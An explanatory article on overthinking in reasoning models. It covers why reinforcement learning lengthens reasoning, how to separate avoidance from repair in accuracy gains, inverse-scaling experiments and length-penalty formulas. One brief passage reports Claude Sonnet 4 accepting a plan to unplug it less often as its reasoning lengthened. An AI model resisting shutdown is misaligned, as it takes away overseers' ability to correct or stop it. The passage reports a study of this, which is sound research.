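# Length penalties and adaptive thinking budgets as remedies for overthinking in reasoning models

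## What is overthinking, and what would it mean to cure it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before giving its final answer. Language models generate text in tokens, each about a word or a piece of a word. The usual measure of how long a model has reasoned is the number of tokens in its chain of thought, called thinking tokens. More thinking tokens often lead to better answers, but a model can also keep reasoning after the extra text has stopped improving its answer. Researchers call this overthinking, and in the worse cases the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one as it continues.

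Several techniques now make models reason more briefly, and some of them also raise accuracy. Accuracy may rise because the model's long reasoning has become more reliable, or because the model now seldom reasons long enough to reach the point where it fails. An overall score is consistent with either explanation, but the difference matters to users whose problems need long reasoning.

### Why training lengthens reasoning

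Reasoning models learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. This is easiest when a program can check the answer. In mathematics, the trainer can compare the model's final number with the known one. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that a long-form proof offers no such immediate reward.

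DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described one recipe in detail. For each question the system samples 16 responses. A response earns reward for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning inside the required tags; no reward depends on the content of the reasoning. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then turns each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

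Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative advantage. During the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average response also grew steadily longer, although the training did not reward length itself.

DeepSeek-AI took the growth in response length as a sign that the model had learned to use more thinking time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found another cause in the training algorithm, GRPO, which divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token receives a correction of −0.01 when the response is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Because longer wrong answers are corrected less per token, wrong answers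 grow longer during training.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute that explanation because the sum over tokens grows along with the divisor, but they arrive at the same tendency. A negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ends the response, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. They also used PPO, an older algorithm, to train a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response was wrong and got the same negative reward, but the training loss (the quantity the algorithm tries to reduce) still fell as responses lengthened.

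Two further experiments support the same conclusion. In a case study on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) compares a run that kept only the updates from above-average responses with one that kept only the updates from below-average responses. It attributes the initial growth in length entirely to the below-average responses. *Logic-RL* (2025) describes a model that improved in training while its responses became slightly shorter.

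Responses tend to lengthen during training, but not always. Fatemi and colleagues note that responses often shrink early in training with no loss of accuracy, and in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shortened responses to audio questions to almost nothing. Response length therefore probably depends partly on details of the training set-up, so a long chain of thought is weak evidence that the problem needed one.

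### Wasted tokens and lost answers

The term "overthinking" caught on with *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024), which reported that reasoning models of the time used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to add 2 and 3. One response contained 13 separate solutions, the first of which reached the correct answer after 39 of the response's 901 tokens. On three sets of school and competition mathematics problems, when a model reached a correct answer at all, its first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. The later solutions added little and did little harm, and Chen and colleagues treated them mainly as wasted computation.

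Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish the extra computation that overthinking uses from the harm it does. They split a finished chain of thought into steps, cut it off after each one, and append a fixed phrase that makes the model answer at once. They treat the reasoning as sufficient at the earliest cut that yields the correct answer. Everything the model wrote after that point counts as overthinking, which comes in two forms.

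Verbose overthinking wastes tokens but leaves a correct answer correct, as in the sum with 13 solutions. Harmful overthinking turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In one case, a model was asked about a food web from which the gulls had disappeared. It first answered, correctly, that krill would decrease, but then kept reasoning and switched to herring, although its own explanation had the herring increasing. On AIME 2025, this kind of loss occurred on a third of the problems for each of two language models that Caldarella and colleagues tested.

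Both definitions use the correct answer, which the model does not have while it is reasoning. A second calculation that confirms the first looks wasteful only in hindsight, and the same habit may catch an error on the next problem. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) therefore counts overthinking from a later "convergence point", after which further reasoning brings sharply diminishing returns, and observes that returning to an earlier answer after exploring others makes that answer considerably more credible. Luck is also a problem, because a forced guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and a long trace gives many chances to guess. Caldarella and colleagues reply that they found more harmful overthinking on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what lucky guessing would produce. The reply is fair, though questions in the two formats may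 differ in other ways too.

A model may still have some indication that it is right. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work that finds signals of correctness in models' internal states, which the models don't reliably use to check themselves early.

Long reasoning suits arithmetic because a second pass can catch a mistake, but it can lower accuracy on judgment tasks, where the difficulty lies in weighing evidence or deciding what is relevant. Examples include predicting an outcome from ambiguous facts and grading an answer. Suppose a model has to choose the better of two summaries of a contract. One reads smoothly, while the other is clumsy but gets the termination date right. The model has to decide how much the date matters, and each further paragraph of reasoning can introduce another consideration that it overrates. Controlled experiments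 have found that accuracy falls as models reason for longer on some tasks of this sort, a pattern known as inverse scaling in test-time compute.

A similar pattern appears on questions about what the characters in a story believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that errors cluster among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of its three benchmarks. But the models chose those lengths themselves, so the pattern is only suggestive, for reasons discussed below.

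### Four kinds of remedy

A length penalty is a term in the training reward that lowers the reward for longer responses, so that the shorter of two correct answers scores higher. Budget training teaches a model to keep to a thinking budget (a limit or target for the number of thinking tokens), or to decide for each request whether and how long to think, which is called adaptive thinking. Early exit stops the chain of thought during generation when the answer seems ready, for instance when the answer extracted after each step has stayed the same for several steps. Thinking effort is a coarse setting, such as low, medium or high, that the user chooses to adjust how much a model reasons.

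### Avoidance and repair

All four remedies act on length. To find out whether they also make the reasoning better, it helps to sort responses by length and look at two things in each group: what share of all responses falls there, and how many of those are correct. Write p for the share of responses in a length group before treatment and a for their accuracy, and p′ and a′ for the same quantities afterwards. The change in overall accuracy then splits exactly into two sums over the groups:

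change = Σ (p′ − p) × a + Σ p′ × (a′ − a)

The first sum, avoidance, is the gain from changing how often the model produces each length, with accuracy at each length held at its original value. The second, repair, is the gain from higher accuracy at the same length, weighted by how often the model now produces that length.

Two treatments for overthinking can produce nearly equal accuracy in different ways, as an invented example shows. Before treatment, 20% of a model's responses are short, and 95% of these are correct. The other 80% are long, and their accuracy is 80%. Overall accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80% = 83%. One treatment produces model A, which gives short responses 80% of the time and is exactly as accurate at each length as before. Another produces model B, which keeps the original mix of lengths but gets 91% of its long responses right. Both models are about 92% accurate overall.

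| Invented example | Short responses | Accuracy when short | Accuracy when long | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when forced to think long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 20% | 95% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| Model A | 80% | 95% | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| Model B | 20% | 95% | 91% | 91.8% | 91% |

Model A gains 9 points, all from avoidance (0.6 × 95 − 0.6 × 80 = 9), and Model B gains 8.8 points, all from repair (0.8 × (91 − 80) = 8.8), so A scores slightly higher on a leaderboard. When both must reason at length, A's accuracy falls back to its original 80%, while B's stays at 91%.

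Avoidance can still be a real improvement. If the brief answers are as good as the example assumes, model A's users get more correct answers at lower cost, and many of them need nothing else. The weakness appears when something pushes the model back into long reasoning, such as a user selecting high effort or a problem with no short solution.

When a treatment changes both response lengths and the accuracy at each length, the split between avoidance and repair depends on the weights. A third invented model answers briefly 80% of the time and gets 91% of its long responses right. It scores 94.2%, a gain of 11.2 points. The formula above credits 9 points to avoidance and only 2.2 to repair, because long responses are now rare. Weighting repair by the old shares and avoidance by the new accuracies would give the same total, but with 2.4 points for avoidance and 8.8 for repair. The split is therefore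 most useful alongside the plain accuracy at each length, which does not depend on the choice of weights.

### Telling them apart

Four observations separate a model like A from a model like B.

- Accuracy under forced long reasoning is the most direct. Avoidance leaves it where it was, and repair raises it.
- Accuracy at matched length compares old and new responses that use about the same number of thinking tokens. The comparison has to use the same questions, since a treatment can change which questions end up at which length.
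- The rate at which correct answers are lost should fall if the reasoning has become more stable. The denominator matters here. Caldarella and colleagues define their harmful rate as a share of all questions, and that share can fall simply because long responses have become rarer. Suppose that one long response in ten in the invented example reaches the right answer and then abandons it, and that no short response does. The rate over all questions is 8% before treatment and 2% for model A, yet within A's long responses it is still one in ten.
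- Transfer to judgment tasks that played no part in the training shows whether the improvement is tied to the training problems. A habit of brevity can transfer too, however, so a better score on a new task counts as repair only if it holds up at a fixed length.

### Why the lengths have to be imposed

Comparing a model's short and long responses can't by itself show whether longer reasoning causes errors. In many such comparisons, the long responses are much less accurate. Fatemi and colleagues found that one small reasoning model's correct responses to a set of 500 competition problems averaged about 3,500 tokens, and its incorrect ones about 11,500. But hard questions draw both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, which alone could produce the gap.

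Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for question difficulty by sampling 16 responses to every question from ten reasoning models and comparing each response only with others to the same question. For most models, shorter responses were still more often correct, and in mathematics the link was most consistent on harder problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adds that length is related to accuracy mainly on questions the model can solve some of the time. Length hardly matters on easy questions or on those the model always gets wrong. An average over a whole benchmark therefore depends heavily on its mix of questions.

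Even among responses to the same question, a correlation between length and error doesn't show that length causes the error. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and again found the longer ones less accurate. In the individual cases they examined, the long responses typically stemmed from a critical mistake near the start, such as a wrong solution path. They then cut incorrect responses short and had the model continue from the fragment. For most of these responses, continuing from the first 20% of the text gave a much lower chance of success than starting afresh. In such cases, the model kept writing because it had gone wrong early.

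In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts at one question, 80 begin well, finish quickly and are right 95% of the time. The other 20 begin from a false assumption, run long and are right 20% of the time. Long reasoning appears to hurt accuracy here, but cutting those 20 attempts short would not correct any of the wrong answers if the false assumption was in the opening lines.

The same problem can distort the split into avoidance and repair. Suppose the earlier model, which was 83% accurate, wrote long responses because the questions were harder, and would get 80% of those questions right at any length. A length penalty makes three-quarters of the long responses short. The short group now mixes the old easy questions with many harder ones, so its accuracy drops from 95% to 83.75%. Overall accuracy is still 83%, but the formula gives a nine-point gain from avoidance and a nine-point loss in repair,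 even though the penalty hasn't changed the model's accuracy on any question.

To separate the effect of length from the effects of difficulty and early mistakes, researchers can vary the length of the reasoning on the same questions. They do this in several ways, all imperfect. Caldarella and colleagues force the model to answer from a partial chain of thought. This compares shorter and longer versions of the same reasoning, but the model would not have written the phrase that triggers the answer at that point. Other experimenters extend the reasoning by appending "wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Feng and colleagues cite several studies in which this helped at first but lowered accuracy when repeated.

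Researchers can also train models that differ only in their length control. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) did this in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate average length. However, each point on their curve is a different model, and a model trained under a stronger penalty may reason differently as well as more briefly. The curve can therefore show which penalty gives the best score, but not whether the gain comes from avoidance or repair.

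Feng and colleagues came closest to changing the quality of reasoning directly. They took incorrect responses from two models, found branches of reasoning that the model had abandoned, deleted them, and let the model continue from there. Accuracy rose by roughly 8 to 14 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1, removing the last failed branch raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. An abandoned attempt evidently keeps influencing the text after it. But deleting a branch changes both the content and the length of the text. Replacing the branch with a brief summary preserved most of the gain for DeepSeek-R1, but hardly any for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its first failed branch. The experiment did not test replacing the branch with sound reasoning of equal length, which would separate the effects of content and length.

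## Does longer reasoning itself make judgments worse?

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, instead looked for simple tasks on which extra reasoning does harm. Two of their task types depend on judgment, since the model must ignore irrelevant information in one and weigh facts about a student in the other. They tested nine reasoning models, all from the first half of 2025. Accuracy often fell as the reasoning grew longer, but where it fell depended a good deal on how they varied the length.

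### Three ways to vary the length

In the controlled setup, Gema and colleagues used prompts to request a particular length of reasoning. They stated a thinking budget of up to 16,384 tokens, added a phrase such as "think harder", and told the model in capital letters to use all of its thinking tokens. They also ran most models without extended reasoning. OpenAI's models don't allow that, so for those they compared the built-in low, medium and high settings. Larger budgets produced longer reasoning, but not in proportion. They asked every question at every budget, and each point on the resulting curve averages all the responses to one requested budget.

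In the natural setup, the model answers each question five times without being told a budget. The experimenters sort the five responses from shortest to longest, then compare accuracy across the ranks. Each rank contains one response to every question, so hard questions can't be overrepresented among the longest responses.

The cautioned setup again gives the model a budget, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, but tells it that using the whole budget is optional. Comparing the two setups helps show how much of any damage in the controlled setup comes from the instruction to keep reasoning.

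### Counting with distractors

The counting questions are trivial, and the answer to every one is 2. One question begins with an apple and an orange and ends by asking how many fruits there are. Gema and colleagues inserted one to five distractors between the setup and the final question, using either statements full of numbers and probabilities or snippets of Python code. They chose this design because models in ordinary use often receive irrelevant text, such as loosely related documents that a search tool returns.

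Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right without extended reasoning. As its reasoning lengthened, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions with numerical distractors, and to about 80% on questions with code distractors.

One question describes a board game and a video game, with a 13% probability that they came from abroad and a 61% probability about who gave them. A friend thinks the number of games is highly unlikely to exceed 38 and highly likely to be even. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With the largest budget, it wrote several times that there were two games but kept returning to the percentages. It finally answered 26, because 13 × 2 is an even number below 38. It also treated the word "calculate" in the question as a sign that counting could not be enough.

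DeepSeek R1 had the steepest drop in accuracy as responses got longer. With five distractors in the natural setup, about 70% of its shortest responses were correct, compared with about 30% of its longest. There was no such drop with requested budgets. Gema and colleagues ran a copy of R1 compressed to 4-bit weights, so the size of the drop may differ in the full model.

OpenAI's o3's accuracy stayed close to perfect on the questions with numerical distractors. Gema and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because it wrote shorter reasoning than Opus 4 or R1 on these questions. If so, the experiment doesn't show how accurate o3 would be at the lengths where the other two failed.

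The harmful distractors were the ones that looked like material for a calculation or a program. When the distractors were remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the alignment of language models, accuracy dropped by at most about two percentage points. There was also no inverse scaling on three standard sets of school arithmetic problems, or on a fourth set that adds an easy irrelevant sentence to each problem. However, the models used fewer than 1,000 thinking tokens on those problems, so the experiment did not test the effect of long reasoning on ordinary arithmetic.

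Another variant made trivial questions resemble famous paradoxes. One question says there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the models often recognised the birthday paradox and began to solve it. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate here under requested budgets, apparently because they made the familiar puzzle harder to recognise and the actual question easier to see. In these cases, the models first misread the question, which then led to the long calculation.

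### Predicting grades

In the second judgment task, the model predicts a real student's grade between 0 and 10. It works from a record of the student's gender, stress level and daily hours of study, sleep, exercise, socialising and other activities. Gema and colleagues used records from 500 students and measured the root mean square error, an average of the prediction errors that gives large ones extra weight.

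Study hours are the best predictor of the true grade in this dataset, with a correlation of 0.73. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours. As the reasoning budget grew, the predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely, and the error rose.

For example, one student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent 9 hours on physical activity. The true grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without extended reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In both longer attempts, its reasoning was that so much exercise and so little sleep must harm the student's work. It gave too much weight to exercise and sleep, which are weak predictors of grades in this population, though the argument is plausible and nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

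When the prompt contained no examples, requested budgets clearly raised the error for only four of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning, and the other four showed no clear trend.

Gema and colleagues then added the records and true grades of 8 or 16 other students to the prompt. Errors fell for all nine models. Without these examples, larger budgets had clearly made four of the models worse. With them, only o3-mini still did worse as it reasoned longer, and none of the five other models began to do so. The models looked for the example students most like the one whose grade they were predicting and based their predictions on them. One student who studied 9.5 hours a day closely resembled an example student who studied 9.4 hours and had a grade of 8.98. The first student's true grade was also 8.98, and Opus 4 predicted 8.7 without extended reasoning and 8.9 with the largest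 budget.

The examples improved the model's predictions at every requested reasoning budget, so the gain did not depend on cutting the reasoning short. Their value as a remedy is limited, though, partly because they made the task easier by supplying facts about these particular students that the model previously had to guess. The model's weights also stayed the same, so nothing suggests that it would weigh the evidence any better without the examples.

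The examples also have to match the case being predicted. Gema and colleagues built a version of the data in which students who study more get better grades overall, but worse grades within each subgroup. The error was between 0.2 and 0.25 with examples from a student's own subgroup, and between 1.2 and 1.5 with examples from a different one. Reasoning length made almost no difference in either case. Good examples kept the models' predictions steady over long reasoning, but long reasoning did not help them notice misleading examples.

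### Logic puzzles and shutdown questions

The logic puzzles, known as zebra puzzles, call for deduction more than judgment. Several people stand in a row, each with different properties such as a hobby, sport and favourite flower, and the model uses dozens of clues to work out who stands where. The largest puzzles have eight people and eight properties. Gema and colleagues estimate that solving one of these directly takes about 6,400 tokens, well within the budgets.

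In the natural setup, longer responses were less accurate for all nine models. Requested budgets gave a quite different result. Four models became more accurate overall as they reasoned for longer, and the other five showed no clear trend. (The main text describes R1 as declining sharply here too, but the summary table and the appendix both class its results as noisy or flat.)

Gema and colleagues read some of the shortest and longest responses that the model wrote when it could choose its own length. In the shortest, the model tended to work through the clues methodically, while in the longest it tested one arrangement after another and doubted its earlier deductions. They conclude that models are more prone to overthinking in this setting than with an imposed budget. But the model may equally have written a long response because its reasoning had already gone wrong.

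Gema and colleagues also asked the models how they felt about a plan to unplug them. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning lengthened, the share of its answers accepting the plan fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, and most of the 15 sets of safety questions showed no clear trend with reasoning length.

### Length or confusion?

In a LessWrong thread about the paper, one contributor raised the same doubt about the results in general. Confusion about a question may cause a model both to reason for longer and to answer wrongly.

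This effect could be large even among responses to the same question. In the previous section's hypothetical question, one attempt in five starts badly, runs long and is right 20% of the time, while the rest finish quickly and are right 95% of the time. If an experimenter samples five attempts at each of many such questions and ranks each question's attempts by length, the expected accuracy from shortest to longest is 95%, 94%, 91%, 75% and 45%. Changing an attempt's length would not have changed its accuracy in this example. Accuracy still falls by 50 points because the longest of five attempts has a 67% chance of being one that started badly.

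Natural rankings are therefore weak evidence that longer reasoning does harm. Requested budgets are stronger evidence because the experimenter sets the budget before the model starts, so confusion during an attempt can't affect the budget it was given. Responses to the same request also vary in length, as the contributor pointed out, but Gema and colleagues average over all the responses to a request, including confused ones, so this variation can't produce a difference between budgets.

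The table counts the models whose results clearly worsened as their reasoning got longer. Gema and colleagues required a change of more than two percentage points in accuracy, or more than 0.05 in the grade error, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

| Task | Worse with larger requested budget (of 9 models) | Worse with longer natural response (of 9 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | 3 | 7 |
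| Counting, code distractors | 3 | 2 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 2 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 1 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 9 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of 45 cases under natural ranking and in 11 under requested budgets. The gap is consistent with confusion explaining part of the natural pattern, and it is widest on the logic puzzles, where a wrong deduction can lead a model to try many fruitless arrangements. On grade prediction, however, natural length made little difference to most models, while requesting more reasoning made several of them worse, which confusion can't easily explain.

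However, asking a model to reason for longer also changes how it reads the question. Telling it to spend 16,000 tokens counting two games implies that the question has a catch, and a model looking for a catch will soon consider the percentages. The comparison with no extended reasoning has a similar flaw, because it changes the model's mode and instructions as well as the length.

The cautioned setup removes the order to use every token, though a large stated budget may still imply that the question is hard. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 still got worse with larger budgets on both counting tasks, as did all three Claude models on the grades task without examples. But Opus 4 lost less accuracy to the code distractors than when ordered to use every token, and both Claude 4 models lost less on the grades task. That order therefore seems to cause part of the harm, at least for these models. On the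 logic puzzles, however, o3-mini and o4-mini improved with larger budgets when told to use them up and got worse when told they didn't have to.

With the grade examples, the decline disappeared for three of the four models that had clearly shown one, even though the models were still told to use every token. So neither longer reasoning nor that instruction is enough to make a judgment worse. There must also be a source of error, such as a plausible factor whose real weight the model doesn't know. Longer reasoning gives the model more opportunities to include such factors.

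The evidence shows only that asking some models to reason for longer made some of their judgments worse. It can't show how common the problem is, because Gema and colleagues designed most of the tasks to expose it. On an older collection of tasks, chosen because larger models do worse on them than smaller ones, extra reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. The results also come from models from early 2025, and models released in 2026 may not fail in the same way.

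### Making a model continue

Experimenters can also lengthen reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this several times per problem with three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

In Ghosal and colleagues' tests on grade-school arithmetic problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. Extending the reasoning further, to nearly 16,000 tokens, lowered accuracy to 70.3%. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and on two harder sets of mathematics problems. Gema and colleagues found no such fall on the same arithmetic problems, but the two results don't conflict, since Gema's models used fewer than 1,000 tokens, a range in which Ghosal's model was still improving.

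This design answers much of the confusion objection. The experimenters extended the reasoning whether or not the model was confused, so a bad start can't explain the difference between few extensions and many. But "Wait" also prompts the model to doubt its answer. A model that has solved an addition problem and is then given the word a dozen times may change its answer because of the word, even if the extra length alone would have been harmless.

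Ghosal and colleagues propose that extra thinking mainly spreads out the model's answers. They illustrate this with a simple model in which answers lie along a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance v, the reward follows another bell curve with variance w, and the centres of the two curves are a distance d apart. The expected reward is then:

expected reward = 1/√(2π(v + w)) × exp(−d² / (2(v + w)))

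Suppose the answers cluster tightly around the wrong point. Spreading them out raises the expected reward at first, because more answers land near the right point, but beyond a certain width it lowers the reward, because more answers land far away. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best spread as v = d² − w, where v is the variance of the answers, w is the variance of the reward curve, and d is the distance between their centres. With d = 3 and w = 1, the expected reward is about 0.03 when v is 1, peaks at 0.08 when v is 8, and falls to 0.06 when v is 35. If the centres are close together, with d² no greater than w, any extra spread lowers the expected reward.

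To test the idea, they sampled several final answers after each extension and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers disagree more. On the arithmetic problems, the entropy of the smallest model's answers rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On a harder set, accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points when entropy increased modestly, but fell when entropy increased steeply.

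From this, Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion caused by randomness rather than better reasoning. Their measurements don't fully support this conclusion. In their formula, they assume that the centre of the model's answers stays fixed, so any gain has to come from the spread. The entropy measurements show that the answers became more varied, but not that the centre stayed fixed, so some of the early gain could come from real corrections.

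Their remedy is to use the same number of tokens for several independent responses and take the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens per problem, this raised the smallest model's arithmetic accuracy by about 10 percentage points over a single ordinary response, whereas repeated extension lowered it by about 12. Each response keeps its usual length, so the method avoids very long reasoning rather than making it more reliable.

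Voting might help less with judgment tasks. It works when errors vary, because few responses then give the same wrong answer. Longer reasoning made Opus 4 rely more on sleep and stress when predicting grades, so its mistakes were systematic. If most responses make the same mistake, voting will select the wrong answer.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) also find that extra thinking tokens bring diminishing returns, and that longer reasoning is associated with models abandoning previously correct answers. They add that the best length varies with difficulty, so a single limit will be too short for some problems and too long for others.

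### Distractors in pictures

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) extended the distractor experiments to models that take images as well as text. They added objects to photographs, such as a birdcage beside a dog, and asked the model to classify the main object. They also added irrelevant figures or sentences to geometry problems. Following the natural setup of Gema and colleagues, they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. They tested four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

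Longer responses were again less accurate. But adding distracting objects to the picture lowered accuracy at every rank while leaving the length of the reasoning almost unchanged.

What the model wrote about mattered more than how much it wrote. Bae and colleagues measured what share of the features mentioned in each response belonged to the distractors. For one model, accuracy stayed above 97% when the share was below 20% and dropped almost to zero when it exceeded 50%. Because a model might simply describe the wrong object after choosing it, they tested whether the descriptions affected the answer by blocking the final answer from drawing directly on the words that described the distractors. Accuracy rose, which suggests that those words do influence the answer.

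Adding irrelevant sentences (distractors) to a geometry question lengthened the reasoning. The average response grew from 2,558 words with one distractor to 3,181 with four. Sentences that mentioned a distractor made up 89% of the added text, although a stricter count of phrases puts the share at 41%. In much of the added text, the model was working through material it should have ignored, so comparing long and short responses mixes the effect of length with the effect of the distractors.

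Two further experiments by Bae and colleagues strengthen the confusion objection. In one, they varied the resolution of the images, and responses at the lowest resolutions were longer and less accurate. Bae and colleagues take this to mean that a poor image leads the model into long reasoning, where accuracy is low. But a poor image also makes the object harder to recognise, which could separately cause the extra length and the errors. Because the experiment varied the image and not the length of the reasoning, it can't show which explanation is right.

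In the other experiment, they requested budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The three requests produced responses of nearly the same length, so they couldn't be used to plot accuracy against length. But all three produced much longer responses than the natural setup, with nearly identical accuracy. If length itself caused the errors in the natural rankings, the longer responses should have been less accurate. This suggests that for these image tasks, much of the link between length and error comes from which attempts happen to run long.

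On their images, Bae and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than any that Gema and colleagues tested, was consistently less accurate with its built-in thinking budget set to high than with it set to low. When attempts are ranked by their natural length, the longer ones might be less accurate because the model was confused and so reasoned for longer. That can't explain this result, which compares two budget settings.

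Bae and colleagues also tried to correct what the models attend to. They used photographs of land birds and water birds, some with a misleading background, such as a water bird over a field. Telling the models to reason from the bird's own features raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 1.8 to 4 percentage points. Three of the four models also wrote shorter responses, so part of their gain could be avoidance. The fourth, Intern-S1-mini, gained 2 points on the misleading photographs while its responses there grew from about 670 to 710 tokens, which looks more like repair. However, it lost 0.8 points on photographs with a fitting background, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

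## What does a length penalty teach a model?

If asking a model to reason for longer can make its answers worse, an obvious remedy is to train it to reason less. A length penalty does this through the reward. Most of the methods described here use GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, or a close relative, so the effect of a response on training depends on how its reward compares with those of the model's other attempts at the same question.

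*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the simplest penalised reward. A correct response of L tokens scores 1 − γL, where γ is a small penalty per token, and a wrong response scores 0.

Suppose γ is 0.0001 and the model answers one question four times. Three responses are correct and use 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the fourth is wrong and uses 2,000. They score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, so the mean is 0.525. Training makes the 5,000-token response less likely, even though it is correct, because its score is slightly below the mean.

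Peng and colleagues trace this to what they call dilution of the length baseline. If p is the share of the group that is correct and M is the average length of the correct responses, then a correct response of L tokens has the advantage

(1 − p) − γ × (L − p × M)

The first bracket rewards the response for being correct, and the rest penalises its length. But the formula compares L with p × M, which is less than the real average, M, whenever the group contains a wrong answer. Here p is 0.75 and M is 3,000, so the comparison is with 2,250 tokens, and the longest response gets 0.25 − 0.275 = −0.025. If the formula used M instead, that response would get 0.25 − 0.2 = +0.05, and training would reinforce it slightly.

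Replacing the group mean with the mean of the correct answers, 0.7, would make the problem worse. The longest response would then get −0.2, because it would no longer gain from being right where another attempt was wrong. Peng and colleagues instead compare each response's correctness with the whole group and, separately, its length with the correct responses only.

| Response | Reward | Advantage with one group mean | Advantage with separate comparisons |
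|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.9 | +0.375 | +0.45 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | +0.175 | +0.25 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 0.5 | −0.025 | +0.05 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | −0.525 | −0.75 |

Dilution lowers each of the three correct responses by 0.075 and raises the wrong one by 0.225, which weakens the reward for being correct. The gaps between the correct responses are the same in both columns, so the preference for short correct answers over long ones doesn't change.

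### How the formulas differ

A fixed cost per token takes no account of how long a question's answers usually are, and several methods replace it with a relative one. Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give a formula that they credit to Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

penalty = (L − shortest length in the group) / (longest length − shortest length)

One kind of length penalty scales each response's length from 0 for the shortest response to a question to 1 for the longest, multiplies this by a coefficient, and subtracts the result from the correctness reward. The shortest response receives no penalty and the longest receives the full penalty, whether the question takes 500 tokens or 10,000. But the formula exaggerates small differences. If every response had between 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, the longest would still receive the full penalty.

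Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only correct responses. They measure how far each one lies from the average length of the correct responses to the same question, in standard deviations, and pass the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

reward if correct = 1 − α × sigmoid((L − mean) / standard deviation)

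The coefficient α is below 1, so even an extremely long correct response scores more than a wrong one, which gets 0. With α at 0.2, the three correct responses in the example score about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. All three scores are above the group mean of 0.675, so training reinforces all three responses, including the longest.

Arora and Zanette prove that under ideal conditions this penalty does not reduce accuracy. Their proof assumes that the model can learn the best response to each question independently and can produce at least one correct response to every question. Under these assumptions, the model earns the highest reward by always answering correctly. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so learning to answer one question briefly can change how it answers another.

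Arora and Zanette also show how GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel the penalty coefficient α. Suppose every response in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest response is then α/2 above the mean, and the standard deviation is α/√12. Dividing the first by the second gives √3, or about 1.73, whatever the value of α. So on questions that the model always gets right, a mild penalty has the same effect as a severe one. When they trained with the division, length and accuracy both dropped quickly, so they left it out.

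Methods also differ in whether they penalize wrong answers for length. If they do, and every response to a hard question is wrong, the scores differ only by length, so training reinforces the shortest wrong answer. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, all the responses score 0 and the question doesn't change the model. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that earlier work found training more stable when only correct answers were penalized. The paper calls the reason an open question, but this difference may be part of it.

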